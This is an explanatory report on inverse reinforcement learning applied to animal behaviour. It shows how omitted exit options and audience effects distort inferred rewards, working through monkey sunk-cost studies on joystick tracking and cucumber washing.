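# Omitted actions and audience effects in inverse reinforcement learning from animal behaviour

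## How a reward is inferred from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a decision maker values from its choices. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a programmer specifies the reward and an artificial agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. In IRL, the researcher instead supplies a record of behaviour, and the computer looks for a reward function under which that behaviour would be a good choice. A reward function assigns numbers to states or actions to represent what the decision maker values.

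Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, wanted to use the method to teach machines skills by demonstration and to find the reward that a natural system, such as an animal, is optimising. Lecture slides from McGill University (2024) give bee foraging and birdsong as examples of the second use. Researchers have fitted reward functions to the behaviour of real animals, including mice in mazes. Economists separately developed much the same mathematics under the name of dynamic discrete choice, and Rawat and Rust (2026) survey both traditions in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

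Before inferring a reward, the researcher has to list the actions available to the animal and the factors that influenced its choice. Either list may be incomplete. An animal in a laboratory task can often stop working, but a model that lists only the task's own responses omits that action. Many animals also behave differently when another individual watches them, which psychologists call an audience effect, but a model whose states describe only the task omits the watcher. Omitted items still affect the animal's behaviour, so the researcher can misread persistence as a serious mistake or treat the missing item's influence as part of the reward.

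### A mouse at a water spout

Suppose a hypothetical thirsty mouse is at a spout that delivers water after an unpredictable delay. The numbers in this example are invented. The mouse can be in one of two states, waiting at the spout or finished with the trial. While waiting, it can wait another second or walk away, and these two actions make up its choice set. Transitions are the probabilities of moving from one state to another after each action. Waiting another second brings water with probability 0.2, which ends the trial, and otherwise leaves the mouse waiting. Walking away always ends the trial.

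Suppose the reward is 5 for a drink, −0.2 for each second of waiting and 0 for walking away. If each second of waiting has a 0.2 chance of producing a drink, it yields 0.2 × 5 − 0.2 = 0.8 on average. A discount factor, gamma (γ), shrinks a reward for every step of delay; with γ = 0.9, a reward two seconds away counts for 0.81 of its full value. The states, actions, transitions, rewards and discount factor together form a Markov decision process, the standard description of a problem in which what happens next depends only on the present state and action.

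A reward function alone does not predict behaviour. For that the researcher needs a behavioural model, meaning an assumed rule that turns rewards into choices. Most IRL algorithms use one of three, as Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The simplest assumes that the animal always takes the best action. The other two assume noisy maximisation, and both use the softmax choice rule:

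P(a|s) = exp(β Q(s,a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s,a′))

Here P(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s, and Q(s,a) is the value of that action, including everything that follows from it. The sum in the denominator runs over every action a′ in the choice set. The parameter beta (β) sets how closely choice follows value. At β = 0 the animal picks at random, and as β grows it comes ever closer to always picking the best option. (Many papers use the inverse of β and write it as a temperature or a noise scale.)

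The values themselves come from a pair of equations, the soft Bellman equations:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

V(s) = (1/β) ln Σ exp(β Q(s,a))

In the first equation, the value of an action is its immediate reward r(s,a) plus the discounted value of the next state s′, averaged (E) over the states that might come next. In the second, the value of a state is a smoothed maximum of the values of the actions available there. It is never less than the largest Q, and it approaches the largest Q as β grows. Each equation depends on the other's result, so a computer starts from a guess and alternates between them until the values stop changing. For the mouse, at β = 1, the final values are V = 3.03 for the waiting state and Q = 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 3.03 = 2.98 for waiting, against 0 for walking away. Under the softmax rule, the mouse then waits on 95% of occasions.

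Rawat and Rust describe two justifications for using the logarithm of a sum instead of a plain maximum. In the economists' version, the animal always does what is best for it at that moment, but passing influences that the researcher cannot see raise or lower each option's appeal. If those influences have one particular bell-shaped distribution (the type 1 extreme value distribution), the softmax rule and the log-sum can both be derived exactly. In the machine-learning version, the agent gets a bonus for entropy, which means spreading its choices across the options. The equations are the same, but in the economists' version the apparent noise consists of real preferences that nobody recorded.

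An example in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) shows a consequence of the log-sum that matters later in this report. Three equally good routes lead from A to B. Two share their first street, and the third starts on a different one. Ziebart and colleagues assign each whole route a probability that rises exponentially with its reward, so each of the three gets one third. An alternative rule applies softmax at each junction to the value of the best route onward. Both first streets have the same value under this rule, so the third route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each.

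With β = 1 and no discounting, the soft Bellman equations reproduce the one-third probability of each route. The shared street ends in two equally good ways on, so the log-sum adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the value of getting there, which makes that street twice as likely to be chosen. The number of options listed at a later point therefore affects the value of everything that leads to it, so leaving an option off the list also causes errors at earlier points.

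### From choice frequencies back to values

To run the inference backwards, take the softmax probabilities of two actions in the same state and divide one by the other. The denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

ln(P(a|s) / P(a′|s)) = β [Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′)]

Suppose a researcher doesn't know how much a mouse values waiting or leaving, but observes that it waits 95% of the time and leaves 5%. At β = 1, the inferred value of waiting exceeds that of leaving by ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. The difference would be 1.10 if the mouse waited 75% of the time, and 4.60 if it waited 99%. The researcher can infer the size of the difference only because the mouse sometimes leaves. If an animal always took the best action, its choices would show which action was best but not by how much. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws this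 contrast.

β sets the unit in which rewards are measured. At β = 2, the same 95% choice probability implies a reward difference of only 1.47. Doubling β while halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so a researcher who has only choice frequencies cannot tell a strong preference with a lot of noise from a weak preference with little noise.

All of these values are relative to the options on the list, so adding 10 to the value of both waiting and leaving does not change what the mouse does. If the researcher's choice set contains only waiting, the softmax rule gives waiting a probability of 1 under every reward function, so a thousand recorded seconds of waiting carry no information about how much the mouse wants the water. The fit does not supply the list either, and Skalse and Abate observe that an IRL method generally has to take the sets of states and actions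 as known.

Researchers often limit the alternatives they consider for convenience. Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model to the routes of 25 taxi drivers around Pittsburgh, recorded by GPS over twelve weeks and more than 100,000 miles, on a road network with over 300,000 segments. They compared each driver's route with "a smaller fixed class of reasonably good paths" rather than with every possible route, which made the computation faster and reduced the number of routes that go round in circles. The model performed well on trips held back from the fitting: its most likely route overlapped the driver's real one for about 79% of the distance, against 72% for a model that simply predicted the fastest route. The shortcut seems harmless for predicting taxi routes, but the fitted road costs describe preferences only among the reasonably good paths, and the model did not allow for a driver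 who meant to go round in circles.

To get from values to rewards, the researcher rearranges the first soft Bellman equation and subtracts the discounted future value from each Q. If walking away is assigned a value of 0, waiting has a value of 2.94, the state has a value of ln(19 + 1) = 3.00, and the reward for a second of waiting is 2.94 − 0.72 × 3.00, or about 0.79. This is close to the mouse's original reward of 0.8 because the researcher happened to assign the correct value to walking away. The small difference comes from rounding the choice frequency to 95%.

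### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

The choices do not determine that number. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same behaviour optimal. Even a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that the optimal behaviour also stays the same if one multiplies all rewards by a positive constant, or adds a reward for moving between states based on the difference in some arbitrary "potential" assigned to them.

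Softmax behaviour narrows the field but leaves plenty of room. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed exactly how much. Take any behaviour in which every action has some probability, and pick any numbers v(s) at all as the values of the states. Then there is exactly one reward function that produces both:

r(s,a) = (1/β) ln P(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

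The result follows from counting the unknowns. With n states and k actions in each, the reward function has n × k numbers. The choice probabilities in each state must sum to 1, so the data supply only n × (k − 1) independent values, which leaves n free numbers, one per state.

The table below shows the rewards the formula gives for the hypothetical mouse when the value of a finished trial is fixed at 0. The last column is an original calculation of what each reward predicts if the experimenter changes the task so that, after each second, half of the trials that would have continued end without water. The chance of a drink in each second stays at 0.2.

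| Value chosen for the waiting state | Reward for a second of waiting | Reward for walking away | Waits in the original task | Waits in the changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.05 | −3.00 | 95% | 95% |
| 3.00 | 0.79 | 0 | 95% | 80% |
| 10 | 2.75 | 7.00 | 95% | 16% |

In the first row, the mouse gets almost no reward from waiting and finds leaving unpleasant. In the last row, it likes leaving very much and stays only because waiting gives it the chance of more reward later, including the reward of leaving. All of these accounts predict the same 95% in the original task, so no amount of data from that task could separate them, but the changed task does.

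Cao and colleagues show that a researcher can infer the reward up to a constant by observing the same decision maker under two different discount factors, or in two environments with sufficiently different transitions. Animal experimenters can change the environment more easily than most researchers. But the result assumes that the list of actions is correct in both environments.

The more usual remedy is to assume the missing number. Economists pick an "anchor" action in each state, often doing nothing or leaving, and treat its reward as known. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous". If the assumed reward is wrong, the estimated rewards are wrong and predictions for a new situation can fail, even though the model still fits the observed choices perfectly. They give a trivial case in which the reward of each action is set to the logarithm of its observed probability (first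 row of the table). The fit is perfect, but the reward is little more than the behaviour written in another notation. Ramachandran and Amir instead infer a probability distribution over reward functions, combining the evidence of the choices with prior assumptions. This makes the ambiguity more explicit but does not remove it, because where the data cannot distinguish two rewards, their relative probability depends only on the prior.

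How much a wrong reward matters depends on the purpose of the inference. Skalse and Abate distinguish an engineer who wants a machine to copy a skill, and can accept a wrong reward if it yields the right behaviour, from an investigator who wants to know what the observed agent prefers. Anyone studying animals is normally in the second position. The behavioural model is a separate source of error. In *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) report that inference assuming perfect optimality is highly sensitive to errors in this model. Inference that applies the softmax rule to ordinary values, calculated with a plain maximum instead of the log-sum, tolerates at least moderate errors. Inference that uses the soft Bellman equations lies somewhere between the two.

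### What it means to call behaviour costly

Researchers sometimes call an animal's behaviour "costly" under a model, meaning that it yields less reward than another available option, given an assumed reward function and choice set. The usual measure is the optimal advantage, which is the value of the chosen action minus the value of the best available action. Both values assume that the animal chooses optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage is zero for the best action and negative for all others.

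Suppose a researcher decides beforehand that a drink is worth 1 to the mouse, a second of waiting is worth −0.3, and walking away is worth 0. A second of waiting then yields 0.2 × 1 − 0.3 = −0.1 on average, so the mouse should leave immediately. Every second it stays has an advantage of −0.1, and a mouse that always holds out for the water ends up with −0.1/(1 − 0.72) = −0.36 instead of 0. The same behaviour is no longer a mistake if the researcher leaves walking away out of the choice set, because waiting is then the only option and has an advantage of zero. Nor is it a mistake if walking away is included but worth −0.5, perhaps because a long time-out follows every abandoned trial, since holding out is still worth −0.36.

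That calculation judged behaviour against a reward fixed in advance, whereas IRL infers the reward from the behaviour, and the two are easy to confuse. For the same persistent mouse, the calculation gives a loss, while IRL tends to infer a higher reward for waiting or a lower one for leaving. If the reward can take any value in every state, IRL can never show that an animal is making a consistent mistake, because the formula of Cao and colleagues always supplies a reward that makes the habit sensible. Restricting the reward to a few features, such as the volume of water and the seconds elapsed, makes a poor fit possible again, although some of the misfit may be mistaken for noise and appear as a low β. A claim that an animal persists at a loss therefore needs a reward determined independently of the persistence, for instance from the amount of juice the experimenter delivered.

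Even with a reward fixed in advance, a shortfall can have more than one cause. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which Anderson and colleagues treated the reward as known, 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and used the players' choices of serve direction to infer what they believed about their chances. Similarly, if the mouse stays longer than the researcher thinks it should, it may want the water more than the researcher supposed, or it may expect the water to come sooner than it does.

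## Two cases in which monkeys persist at an apparent loss

Researchers in two studies of monkeys chose a measure of gain that did not depend on how long the animals persisted. In one, captive monkeys kept a cursor on a moving target to earn food pellets, and the researchers defined the best strategy as the one that needed the least tracking per pellet. In the other, wild macaques cleaned sand off slices of cucumber, and the researchers defined the best cleaning time as the one that removed sand at the highest rate. In both studies, the monkeys persisted longer than the calculated optimum. Both teams suggested a sunk cost effect, a greater tendency to continue because of what one has already put in, regardless of how much more is needed or what remains to be gained.

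### Tracking a target for food

In *Capuchin and rhesus monkeys show sunk cost effects in a psychomotor task*, Watzek and Brosnan (2020) tested 26 capuchins and seven rhesus macaques at Georgia State University. Each monkey used a joystick to steer a cursor onto a circle, which then drifted across the screen. A monkey that kept the cursor on the circle for the required time received a banana-flavoured pellet. If the cursor lost contact, the trial ended without a pellet and the next one began immediately. The screen had no quit button, so a monkey quit by letting the circle drift away.

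The required time was 1 second in half the trials, 5 seconds in a quarter and 7 seconds in the rest. Watzek and Brosnan calculated how much more tracking time a monkey should expect at each of three moments in a trial.

| Time already tracked | Average tracking still needed | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.5 s | ½ × 1 + ¼ × 5 + ¼ × 7 |
| 1 s, no pellet | 5 s | ½ × 4 + ½ × 6 |
| 5 s, no pellet | 2 s | only a 7 s trial is possible |

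If no pellet has come after 1 second, the monkey will have to wait another 5 seconds on average, whereas a new trial takes only 3.5, so it should quit. If it has already waited 5 seconds, it should stay for the remaining 2.

Each monkey worked under two conditions. In the unsignalled condition the background stayed white, and the monkey had to judge for itself that 1 second had passed. In the signalled condition the background turned light grey after 1 second if the trial was long, and dark grey after 5 seconds if it was a 7-second trial.

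Before the test, the monkeys had to learn to track. The maximum trial length rose from 1 second to 8 over four training stages, and a monkey moved up after earning the pellet in at least 80% of trials in two separate blocks. Thirteen of the 26 capuchins and six of the seven rhesus macaques passed every stage. The macaques learned much faster. The third stage took them a median of 2.5 blocks, compared with 71 for the capuchins. An animal that often gave up could not pass, so the training probably selected the more persistent capuchins.

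The monkeys that passed then did 960 trials in each condition. They finished almost all of the 1-second trials and fewer of the long ones. Watzek and Brosnan report the differences as ratios of odds, where the odds are the chance of finishing a trial divided by the chance of not finishing it. For capuchins, the odds of finishing were 11 times lower in 5-second trials than in 1-second trials, and 19 times lower in 7-second trials. For rhesus macaques, they were only 4 and 5.5 times lower. The differences are less dramatic as percentages. By these ratios, a capuchin that finished 95% of its 1-second trials would finish 62% of the 5-second trials and 50% of the 7-second trials, and a macaque that also finished 95% of its 1-second trials would finish 82% and 77%.

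The signal made both species quit more often. It lowered the capuchins' odds of finishing by a factor of 2.4 in 5-second trials and 2.9 in 7-second trials, and the macaques' by 1.3 and 1.5. Practice also lowered the odds of finishing, by about 5% per 96 trials for 5-second trials and 6% for 7-second trials, but had no detectable effect on 1-second trials. The decline was steeper with the signal, but both species levelled off while still finishing at least a quarter of the long trials.

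Watzek and Brosnan conclude that the monkeys "persisted 5–7 times longer than was optimal". That figure matches the length of a finished 5- or 7-second trial divided by the 1 second after which the monkey should have quit, so it describes finished long trials, not the average trial. The overall loss is smaller. By this report's calculation, a monkey that always persists tracks for 3.5 seconds per pellet, while one that always quits after 1 second earns a pellet in half its trials and tracks for 2 seconds per pellet. Persisting takes 1.75 times as much tracking for the same food.

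### Did the time already spent matter?

An animal can persist too long because it misjudges what lies ahead, even if the time and effort it has already put in don't affect its choice. Persisting too long is therefore not enough to establish a sunk cost effect, so Watzek and Brosnan compared trials with the same time left. With 3 seconds left, a monkey in a 5-second trial has tracked for 2 seconds and a monkey in a 7-second trial has tracked for 4. The monkeys were more likely to finish when they had already tracked for longer.

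The problem with this comparison is that the monkey does not know which trial it is in. Even in the signalled condition, 5- and 7-second trials look identical until the fifth second. By this report's own calculation, a monkey that has tracked for t seconds, with t between 1 and 5, should expect another 6 − t seconds on average. A monkey that has tracked for 2 seconds expects 4 more, and one that has tracked for 4 seconds expects 2 more, although both have 3 left. Even a monkey that cared only about the future would therefore be more likely to finish in the second case. After 2.5 seconds of tracking, the expected remainder is 3.5 seconds, the same as for a new trial. Beyond that point, continuing is the better choice by Watzek and Brosnan's own standard.

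The comparison also includes only trials still running at the chosen moment, which exposes it to attrition bias, a central issue in the dispute over similar experiments with rodents. The fact that so many monkeys continued past the first second is stronger evidence of a mistake, but whether it was one depends on what they actually lost by quitting.

### The time it takes to start again

The optimality calculation includes only the time spent tracking. It leaves out the time a monkey needs to catch the next target after quitting, the option of resting or ending the session, and the other monkeys within sight or earshot. The first of these is the easiest to add.

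Suppose a monkey takes c seconds to regain contact at the start of each trial. The following calculations are original. A monkey that always persists takes 3.5 + c seconds per pellet. One that always quits after 1 second needs two trials per pellet on average, which take 2(1 + c) seconds. Quitting is therefore faster only if c is less than 1.5. The same threshold applies to the choice within a single trial, because continuing takes 5 more seconds and starting again takes c + 3.5.

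| Time to catch the target (c) | Seconds per pellet if the monkey always persists | Seconds per pellet if it always quits after 1 s | Extra cost of persisting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 3.5 | 2.0 | 75% |
| 0.5 s | 4.0 | 3.0 | 33% |
| 1.0 s | 4.5 | 4.0 | 13% |
| 1.5 s | 5.0 | 5.0 | none |
| 2.0 s | 5.5 | 6.0 | persisting is 8% cheaper |

A pause to eat the pellet would add the same amount to both strategies and leave the threshold where it is.

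Watzek and Brosnan do not report restart times. The cursor began each trial 85 pixels from the target, on a screen 800 pixels wide. Before contact, the target moved only when the cursor did. A practised monkey could probably catch it quickly, but one that steered badly would have had to chase it. The experiment's data are publicly available in the Harvard Dataverse. If they include the time of first contact in each trial, anyone could measure c and see which row of the table applies.

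Penalties for failure would have the same effect as a slow restart. Watzek's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Learning From Mistakes*, describes another computer task at the same laboratory, in which monkeys judged the size of circles and each error led to a 2.5-second timeout. With that timeout in the tracking task, persisting would have been the better strategy even if the restart were instant, because quitting is better only when c and the timeout total less than 1.5 seconds. The tracking task had no timeout, but a monkey that expected one from experience with other tasks would have had a reason to persist, at least until it learned otherwise.

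These calculations assign the same penalty to a second of tracking as to a second of catching. Minamimoto, Hori and Richmond (2012), in *Is Working More Costly than Waiting in Monkeys?*, compared the effects of work and waiting on the motivation of eight rhesus macaques. Each monkey held a bar and released it when a red spot turned green. In some trials it then had to repeat this once or twice more before receiving water. In others it only had to wait, for about as long as the repetitions would have taken. A picture showed the monkey in advance what the trial required, and the researchers treated a higher error rate as a sign of lower motivation. All eight monkeys made more errors as the remaining work or delay increased. For four of them, the error rate rose 1.4 to 2.8 times as steeply with work as with waiting. For the other four, work and waiting had about the same effect.

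If a second of tracking is w times as unpleasant as a second of catching, quitting is better whenever c is below 1.5w. Taking w from the four monkeys that minded the work would raise the threshold to between 2.1 and 4.3 seconds. These thresholds may be too high, since catching the target also takes work and the two tasks are quite different. Still, the more an animal dislikes tracking compared with catching, the harder it is for restart time to justify persistence.

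A slow restart cannot account for all of the results. Background colour did not affect how long the monkeys took to catch the next target, yet both species quit more often when they had the signal. The macaques also learned to track much faster than the capuchins and were probably quicker at catching the target, so they should have lost less by quitting, but they quit less often. A restart time of about a second could still explain part of the persistence, because it would make the benefit of quitting so small that a noisy decision maker would often choose either option.

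### What counts as quitting

In the tracking task, a monkey could quit only by losing the target, which also happened when its hand slipped. The record therefore does not distinguish an exit (any action that ends or abandons a trial) from a failure to keep up. Long trials give the monkey more time to slip, so a lower completion rate on them may not mean that it chose to quit more often.

An original calculation shows roughly how large the problem is. Suppose a monkey never quits on purpose and slips at a constant rate per second, just low enough to reach the 80% success rate needed to pass the last stage of training. It would then finish 94% of 1-second trials, 75% of 5-second trials and 67% of 7-second trials. Compared with 1-second trials, its odds of finishing would be 5.6 times lower in 5-second trials and 8.4 times lower in 7-second trials. The rhesus macaques' actual ratios were smaller,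 at 4 and 5.5, so they may have quit on purpose very rarely. If so, they were even more persistent than their completion rates suggest. The capuchins' ratios were larger, at 11 and 19, but a capuchin that slipped more often could also reach those without quitting on purpose.

Slips do not explain the effects of practice or the signal. With practice a monkey should lose the target less often, but the monkeys finished fewer of the long trials over time. Some monkeys must have been letting go deliberately, which suggests they did discover the exit.

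The monkeys may not have let go as a calculated way to get a shorter trial, though. In the experiment by Minamimoto and colleagues, a monkey that made an error had to repeat the same trial, so errors did not let it escape the work. Monkeys still made more errors when more work remained. In the tracking task, a grey background that meant more work ahead could have reduced a monkey's effort in the same way.

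In earlier experiments, pigeons could quit a trial without failing it. *Macphail (1987) Revisited*, a review of pigeon cognition, describes one in which a bird had to peck a key 10 times for food in half of the trials and 40, 80 or 160 times in the others. The bird could peck a different key at any time to start a new trial. According to Watzek, three of the four pigeons persisted in almost every trial instead of using this escape key. The effect disappeared when a colour change showed that the short requirement had passed, or when the long requirements became much longer. Providing an obvious exit therefore does not ensure that an animal will use it. But a bird ignoring a separate key is clearer evidence of persistence than a monkey keeping hold of a target.

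The monkeys may also have persisted because of their training. In its final stage, the required time was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 8 seconds. After t seconds of tracking, the average remaining time was (8 − t)/2, which is always less than the average of 4 seconds that a new trial would need. The monkeys therefore learned the task when quitting never saved time on average, and the test reversed this without warning. The gradual increase in quitting is consistent with the monkeys slowly abandoning an expectation from training. However, Watzek and Brosnan found no effect of the amount of training on completion, and the macaques, which had the least training, persisted the most.

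### Resting, stopping and other monkeys

Between trials, the target stayed still until the monkey moved the cursor, so a monkey could rest for as long as it liked, but it could not rest while tracking. Quitting therefore let it rest or end the session sooner. If adding these options to the model changes anything, it makes persistence look like a greater loss.

The same options do raise a doubt about whether the monkeys were trying to minimise tracking at all. None of them was short of food, and they could do as many trials as they wanted each day, but the whole experiment was fixed at 1,920 trials. By this report's own calculation, a monkey that always persisted without a slip would have earned 1,920 pellets for 112 minutes of tracking, and one that always quit after 1 second would have earned 960 pellets for 32 minutes. A monkey with plenty of time that wanted as many pellets as possible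 should therefore have persisted every time. The monkeys had no obvious way of knowing that the total was fixed, so they probably didn't plan around it. Still, the optimum depends on whether time or trials are scarce, and Watzek and Brosnan assumed that time and effort were.

Minamimoto and colleagues ran each session until the monkey stopped starting new trials. They excluded a few sessions with fewer than 75% of the average number of correct trials, because the monkeys did not seem motivated. Those sessions are informative about how averse the monkeys were to the work, since stopping early was their only real way to avoid it.

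The rhesus macaques worked in their home enclosures, where they could always see and hear other monkeys. The capuchins entered test boxes attached to their group's enclosure. *Endogenous cortisol correlates with performance under pressure on a working memory task*, a study of 20 capuchins at the same centre, reports that its subjects stayed in visual and vocal contact with groupmates during testing. Watzek and Brosnan's analysis did not account for which monkeys were nearby. Since every block mixed long and short trials, neighbours cannot easily explain why the monkeys finished fewer of the long ones. Neighbours could have raised or lowered persistence in general, as experiments on observers in other settings suggest. They could also have contributed to the difference between the species, since a capuchin that stopped working could rejoin its group, whereas a macaque was already in its home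 enclosure.

### Washing sand off food

The macaques in the second study were free to walk away, and their companions could take their food. Rosien, Fannin and colleagues (2025) studied long-tailed macaques on Koram Island in Thailand, where tourists throw fruit onto the beach, in *Food-washing monkeys recognize the law of diminishing returns*. Most of the sand there is quartz, which is harder than tooth enamel. The researchers put out three trays, each with three slices of cucumber, 15 metres from the sea. The first tray had almost no sand, the second had a layer of sand under the slices, and the third had sand covering them. Over 101 trials, the researchers recorded 42 monkeys handling food 1,282 times.

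The monkeys either brushed the slices with their hands or carried them to the sea to wash them. When the researchers imitated both methods, brushing removed about 75% of the sand and washing removed 93%. Walking to the water took the monkeys 22 seconds on average. They cleaned sandier food for longer, which is good evidence that they were trying to remove the sand. The median brushing time rose from zero in the cleanest tray to 3.1 seconds in the sandiest, and the median washing time rose from almost zero to 3.3 seconds.

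To calculate the best cleaning time, Rosien and colleagues assumed that t seconds of cleaning removes a fraction t/(k + t) of the sand, so that each further second removes less. The constant k is the time needed to remove half of it, which they estimated as 0.99 seconds for brushing and 0.27 for washing. They then divided the fraction removed by the total time, including the handling time h before cleaning begins:

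R(t) = t / [(k + t)(h + t)]

Setting the derivative of this rate to zero gives t² = kh, so the best cleaning time is √(kh). For brushing, h was the 1 second allowed for looking and reaching. For washing, h also included the walk to the sea.

| Method | Calculated best time | Average observed time | Sand removed at the best time | Sand removed at the observed time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brushing | 0.98 s | 2.97 s | 50% | 75% |
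| Washing | 2.40 s | 3.53 s | 90% | 93% |

The percentages for the best times are this report's own calculations from the researchers' formula. Rosien and colleagues concluded that the monkeys cleaned beyond the point of diminishing returns, and suggested that some of those that washed for too long had fallen for the sunk cost fallacy, having already walked to the sea. They also said the extra washing might be worthwhile if it made the monkeys' teeth last longer.

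The brushing times are evidence against the sunk-cost explanation. Monkeys that brushed their food on the spot had not walked anywhere and so had invested almost nothing, yet they brushed for three times the calculated optimum, while monkeys that had walked to the sea washed for 1.5 times theirs. A longer walk also justifies longer washing, because the next slice will need another walk. The researchers' formula gives a best washing time of 1.3 seconds for the shortest recorded walk (5 seconds) and 4.6 seconds for the longest (78 seconds). To show a sunk-cost effect, a test would have to find that washing time increases with the walk by more than this.

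More likely, the monkeys were not trying to maximise the rate of sand removal. The formula for the best cleaning time does not include the amount of sand on the food, so a monkey following it would clean a buried slice for no longer than a nearly clean one. The monkeys in fact cleaned buried slices for much longer. A brushing monkey that followed the formula would also eat half of the sand.

Suppose instead that a monkey weighs the time it spends cleaning against the sand left on the slice, and that removing all the sand is worth v seconds of its time. The best cleaning time is then √(vk) − k. Inferring v from the observed times, as in inverse reinforcement learning, gives an original estimate of 16 seconds for the monkeys that brushed and 53 seconds for those that washed.

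The estimate for washing changes if the model includes the earlier choice between brushing on the spot and walking to the sea. Washing removed an extra 18% of the sand and took about 22.6 seconds longer, including the walk. That is worth doing only if v is at least 125 seconds, and at that value the best washing time is 5.5 seconds. The observed 3.5 seconds, which was too long under the researchers' objective, is therefore too short under this one. The numbers are rough because the calculation combines averages from different monkeys and assumes that the walk had no other purpose, but the inferred dislike of sand still more than doubles when the model includes the option of not walking.

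Social rank affected washing more than brushing. Dominant monkeys of both sexes strongly preferred to brush, and the highest- and lowest-ranking animals did not wash at all. Rosien and colleagues argue that dominant monkeys need a lot of energy to maintain their position and gain more from eating quickly than from protecting their teeth. The rate of energy intake varied with rank, but the study did not follow tooth wear or reproduction over time, so it did not test whether eating quickly benefits dominant monkeys more in the long term. The argument also doesn't explain why the lowest-ranking monkeys did not wash.

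Competition over the food could explain the behavior of both the highest-ranking and lowest-ranking monkeys. A dominant monkey that walks to the sea leaves the remaining slices to others, and a low-ranking monkey that carries a slice around may lose it. Rosien and colleagues saw very little cleaning when more than three monkeys were at the trays, and left those trials out of the analysis. Their statistical models of the remaining trials included rank, sex and the amount of sand, but not how many other monkeys were present or which ones.

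Competition at the trays gives the monkeys a reason to hurry, so it does not explain why they brushed for so long. If the model included the risk of losing food to a rival during each second of brushing, the calculated best time would be shorter and the monkeys would exceed it by more. Rank had no detectable effect on brushing time. The effect of competition on washing is harder to judge, because a monkey at the water's edge has left its rivals at the trays and may be able to take its time.

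## What a missing exit does to the inferred reward

The macaques' inferred dislike of sand more than doubled when the model included the option of not walking to the sea. Adding an exit to a model can change the inferred reward in a similar way, and the softmax rule and soft Bellman equations give the size of the change. The derivations below are original except where a source is named, and the examples are invented.

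### Leaving an exit out of a single choice

Suppose a rat can press a lever that usually gives food, press a lever that rarely does, or leave the box. It presses the good lever in 63% of trials and the poor lever in 7%, and it leaves in the other 30%. At β = 1, the good lever is worth ln(63/7) = 2.20 more than the poor one and ln(63/30) = 0.74 more than leaving.

A researcher whose model has no exit might delete the trials in which the rat left. The two levers then account for 90% and 10% of the remaining trials, and ln(90/10) is still 2.20. The ratio doesn't change because the softmax denominators cancel, a property economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Guevara (2022), in *A Note on "A survey of preference estimation"*, explains how McFadden used this property in 1978 to estimate values from a subset of the options when the full list was too long to process.

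Deleting the exits removes the comparison with leaving. In the remaining trials, a rat that left 1% of the time and one that left 99% of the time could both press the levers in a ratio of nine to one, so those trials don't show whether a rat barely tolerates the task or much prefers it to leaving.

McFadden's result also requires that the chance of a researcher using a particular list be the same whichever of the listed options the animal chose. Guevara says a later survey of the subject overlooked this condition. If the chances differ, the researcher has to correct for the difference. Suppose someone working from video lists the exit in every trial in which the rat left, but notices the open door in only half of the others. In the trials with the full list, leaving is then twice as common relative to pressing as it should be, so its estimated value is too high by ln 2, or about 0.69.

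A researcher could instead list only the options an individual has chosen before. Guevara shows that the correction for this method disappears as the number of past choices grows, if the chooser's behaviour, the available options and their features all stay the same. These conditions do not hold for a rat that is still learning or is getting full. The list would also omit any exit the rat had not yet used.

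The ratio property is an assumption about behaviour. Suppose the rat is fresh in half of its trials and presses the good lever 90% of the time and the poor one 10%. In the other half it is tired, leaving 60% of the time and pressing each lever 20% of the time. Deleting the exits gives the good lever 79% of the remaining presses. If the door had been locked and the tired rat had divided its presses equally, the figure would have been 70%. The rat appears more discriminating than it is because deleting the exits removes trials in which it was tired.

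### Leaving an exit out of a sequence

Errors also spread when one choice leads to another. Let p(s) be the probability that the animal leaves when it is in state s. The softmax rule can be written as

P(a|s) = exp(β[Q(s,a) − V(s)])

because the sum in its denominator equals exp(βV(s)). The actions other than leaving have a total probability of 1 − p(s). If a researcher keeps their values the same but removes the exit from the log-sum, the value of the state becomes

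V₋(s) = V(s) + (1/β) ln(1 − p(s))

The logarithm of a number below 1 is negative, so the state is worth less without its exit. If an animal leaves the state half the time and β = 1, the reduced model undervalues that state by 0.69.

The animal's earlier choices took the exit into account. To reproduce them, the reduced model needs the same Q for each action that leads to the state, and it has to make up the lost future value with immediate reward:

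r₋(s,a) + γ E[V₋(s′)] = r(s,a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Substituting the expression for V₋ gives the inferred reward:

r₋(s,a) = r(s,a) − (γ/β) E[ln(1 − p(s′))]

The added term is never negative, so in this form the omission can only raise an action's inferred reward. The term is zero for an action that leads only to states the animal never leaves, and largest for actions that lead to states it often leaves. At β = γ = 1, it is 0.05 when the animal leaves the next state 5% of the time, 0.69 at 50%, 2.30 at 90% and 4.61 at 99%. Halving β doubles these values.

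Small errors can add up over a long trial. If the animal has a 10% chance of leaving at each of ten successive points, omitting the exit adds 0.105 to the inferred reward for each step towards one of those points, or 1.05 in total. With no discounting and no chance events, the total is −ln(p)/β, where p is the probability of completing the trial, here 35%. The error also makes longer routes seem more rewarding. If one path to food has four more points than another, and the animal leaves 20% of the time at each, the longer path gains an extra 0.89. A researcher could then conclude that the animal minds distance less than it does.

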